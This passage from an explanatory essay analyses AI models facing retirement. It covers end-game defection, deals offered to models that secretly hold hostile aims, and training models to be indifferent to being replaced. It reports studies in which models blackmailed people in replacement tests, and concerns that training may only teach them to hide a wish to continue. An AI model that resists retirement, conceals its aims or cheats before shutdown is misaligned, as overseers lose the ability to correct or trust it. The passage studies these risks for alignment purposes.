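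This is a good reply to the parable, but it also implies that the threat of withdrawal is a weak deterrent. A model expected to serve for 540 days loses 270 days if the developer withdraws it halfway through, but only one if the developer withdraws it the day before its scheduled retirement. Withdrawal therefore has the least effect in the last rounds, where cooperation most needs support. A model that cares only about its time in service might still conclude that it should cheat before the developer acts. The post's argument applies only to models that care about the distant future and expect people to use their weights in a way that serves what they value.

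### Offering a model a deal

If models expect to be replaced soon, developers could offer them something in return for cooperation. One proposal is aimed at models that secretly pursue their own aims but are too weak to achieve them against human opposition. Such a model can't simply wait until it is stronger, because a successor with different aims may replace it first. This risk gives it a reason to cooperate, and its best chance may be to accept what developers offer for admitting its aims or helping to make later models safe.

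Suppose the model has a 1 percent chance of getting everything it wants by working against people. The developer offers it a share *f* of what it wants, and the model thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the developer will keep its word. If half as much is worth half as much to the model, it should accept if

0.2*f* > 0.01,

so *f* has to be more than 5 percent. If the first gains matter most to the model, a much smaller offer may be enough. For example, if its satisfaction grows with the square root of its share, it should accept anything above 0.25 percent. Doubling the developer's credibility would halve the required share in the first case and divide it by four in the second.

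The developer could pay after the model retires, once better tools for inspecting its records have shown whether it kept the agreement. The model would then still have something to lose on its last day. The developer would have to preserve the weights and records so that someone could later find out what the model did and what it wanted. Because AI models can't enforce contracts in court, the proposal relies on a foundation whose trustees would hold the money and represent the model's interests.

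A deal made in one conversation doesn't automatically bind other instances, which may know nothing about it. The developer would have to put it in those instances' instructions or include it in later training. Paying models to admit hostile aims also gives harmless models a reason to claim such aims, so the developer would need evidence beyond the admission.

Some critics compare such offers to negotiating with terrorists, because paying ransoms encourages more kidnappings. Supporters answer that a model that already has hostile aims will have them with or without an offer, and that the developer is better off learning about them. This answer is more convincing for an existing model than for later ones, which may learn from the first deal that hostile aims can be rewarded.

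### Training models not to mind

Developers might instead train models to be indifferent to retirement. An indifferent model has no reason to resist retirement for its own sake, and the developer doesn't need to offer it anything. Anthropic's results support part of this view, since training almost eliminated misconduct in the company's replacement tests.

Tessera and Janus doubt that this will last. Training may teach a model to conceal a wish to continue instead of removing the wish. They think a wish to continue may help an agent with long tasks, so a developer that suppressed it could lose customers to one that didn't. They also worry that a model with no stake in the future can't form the stable commitments that would make it a trustworthy partner.

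Kutasov and colleagues found some support for the concern about concealment. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios, it almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Training on examples in which an AI gave careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma was more successful. This training reduced misconduct in the tests as much as training on a set of test-like scenarios 28 times as large, and the resulting model also did better in a broader assessment of its conduct.

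An agent that didn't mind being retired could still defect at the end, as players in the ten-round game do even though they don't resist its ending. It might send rejects on the last Monday because its deployer had asked it to save as much money as possible. To keep cooperating, the agent has to give some weight to its partner's interests, or to keeping its word, even when nobody can reward it. Training in ethical reasoning might produce such an agent, but Kutasov and colleagues didn't test their models in a repeated game.
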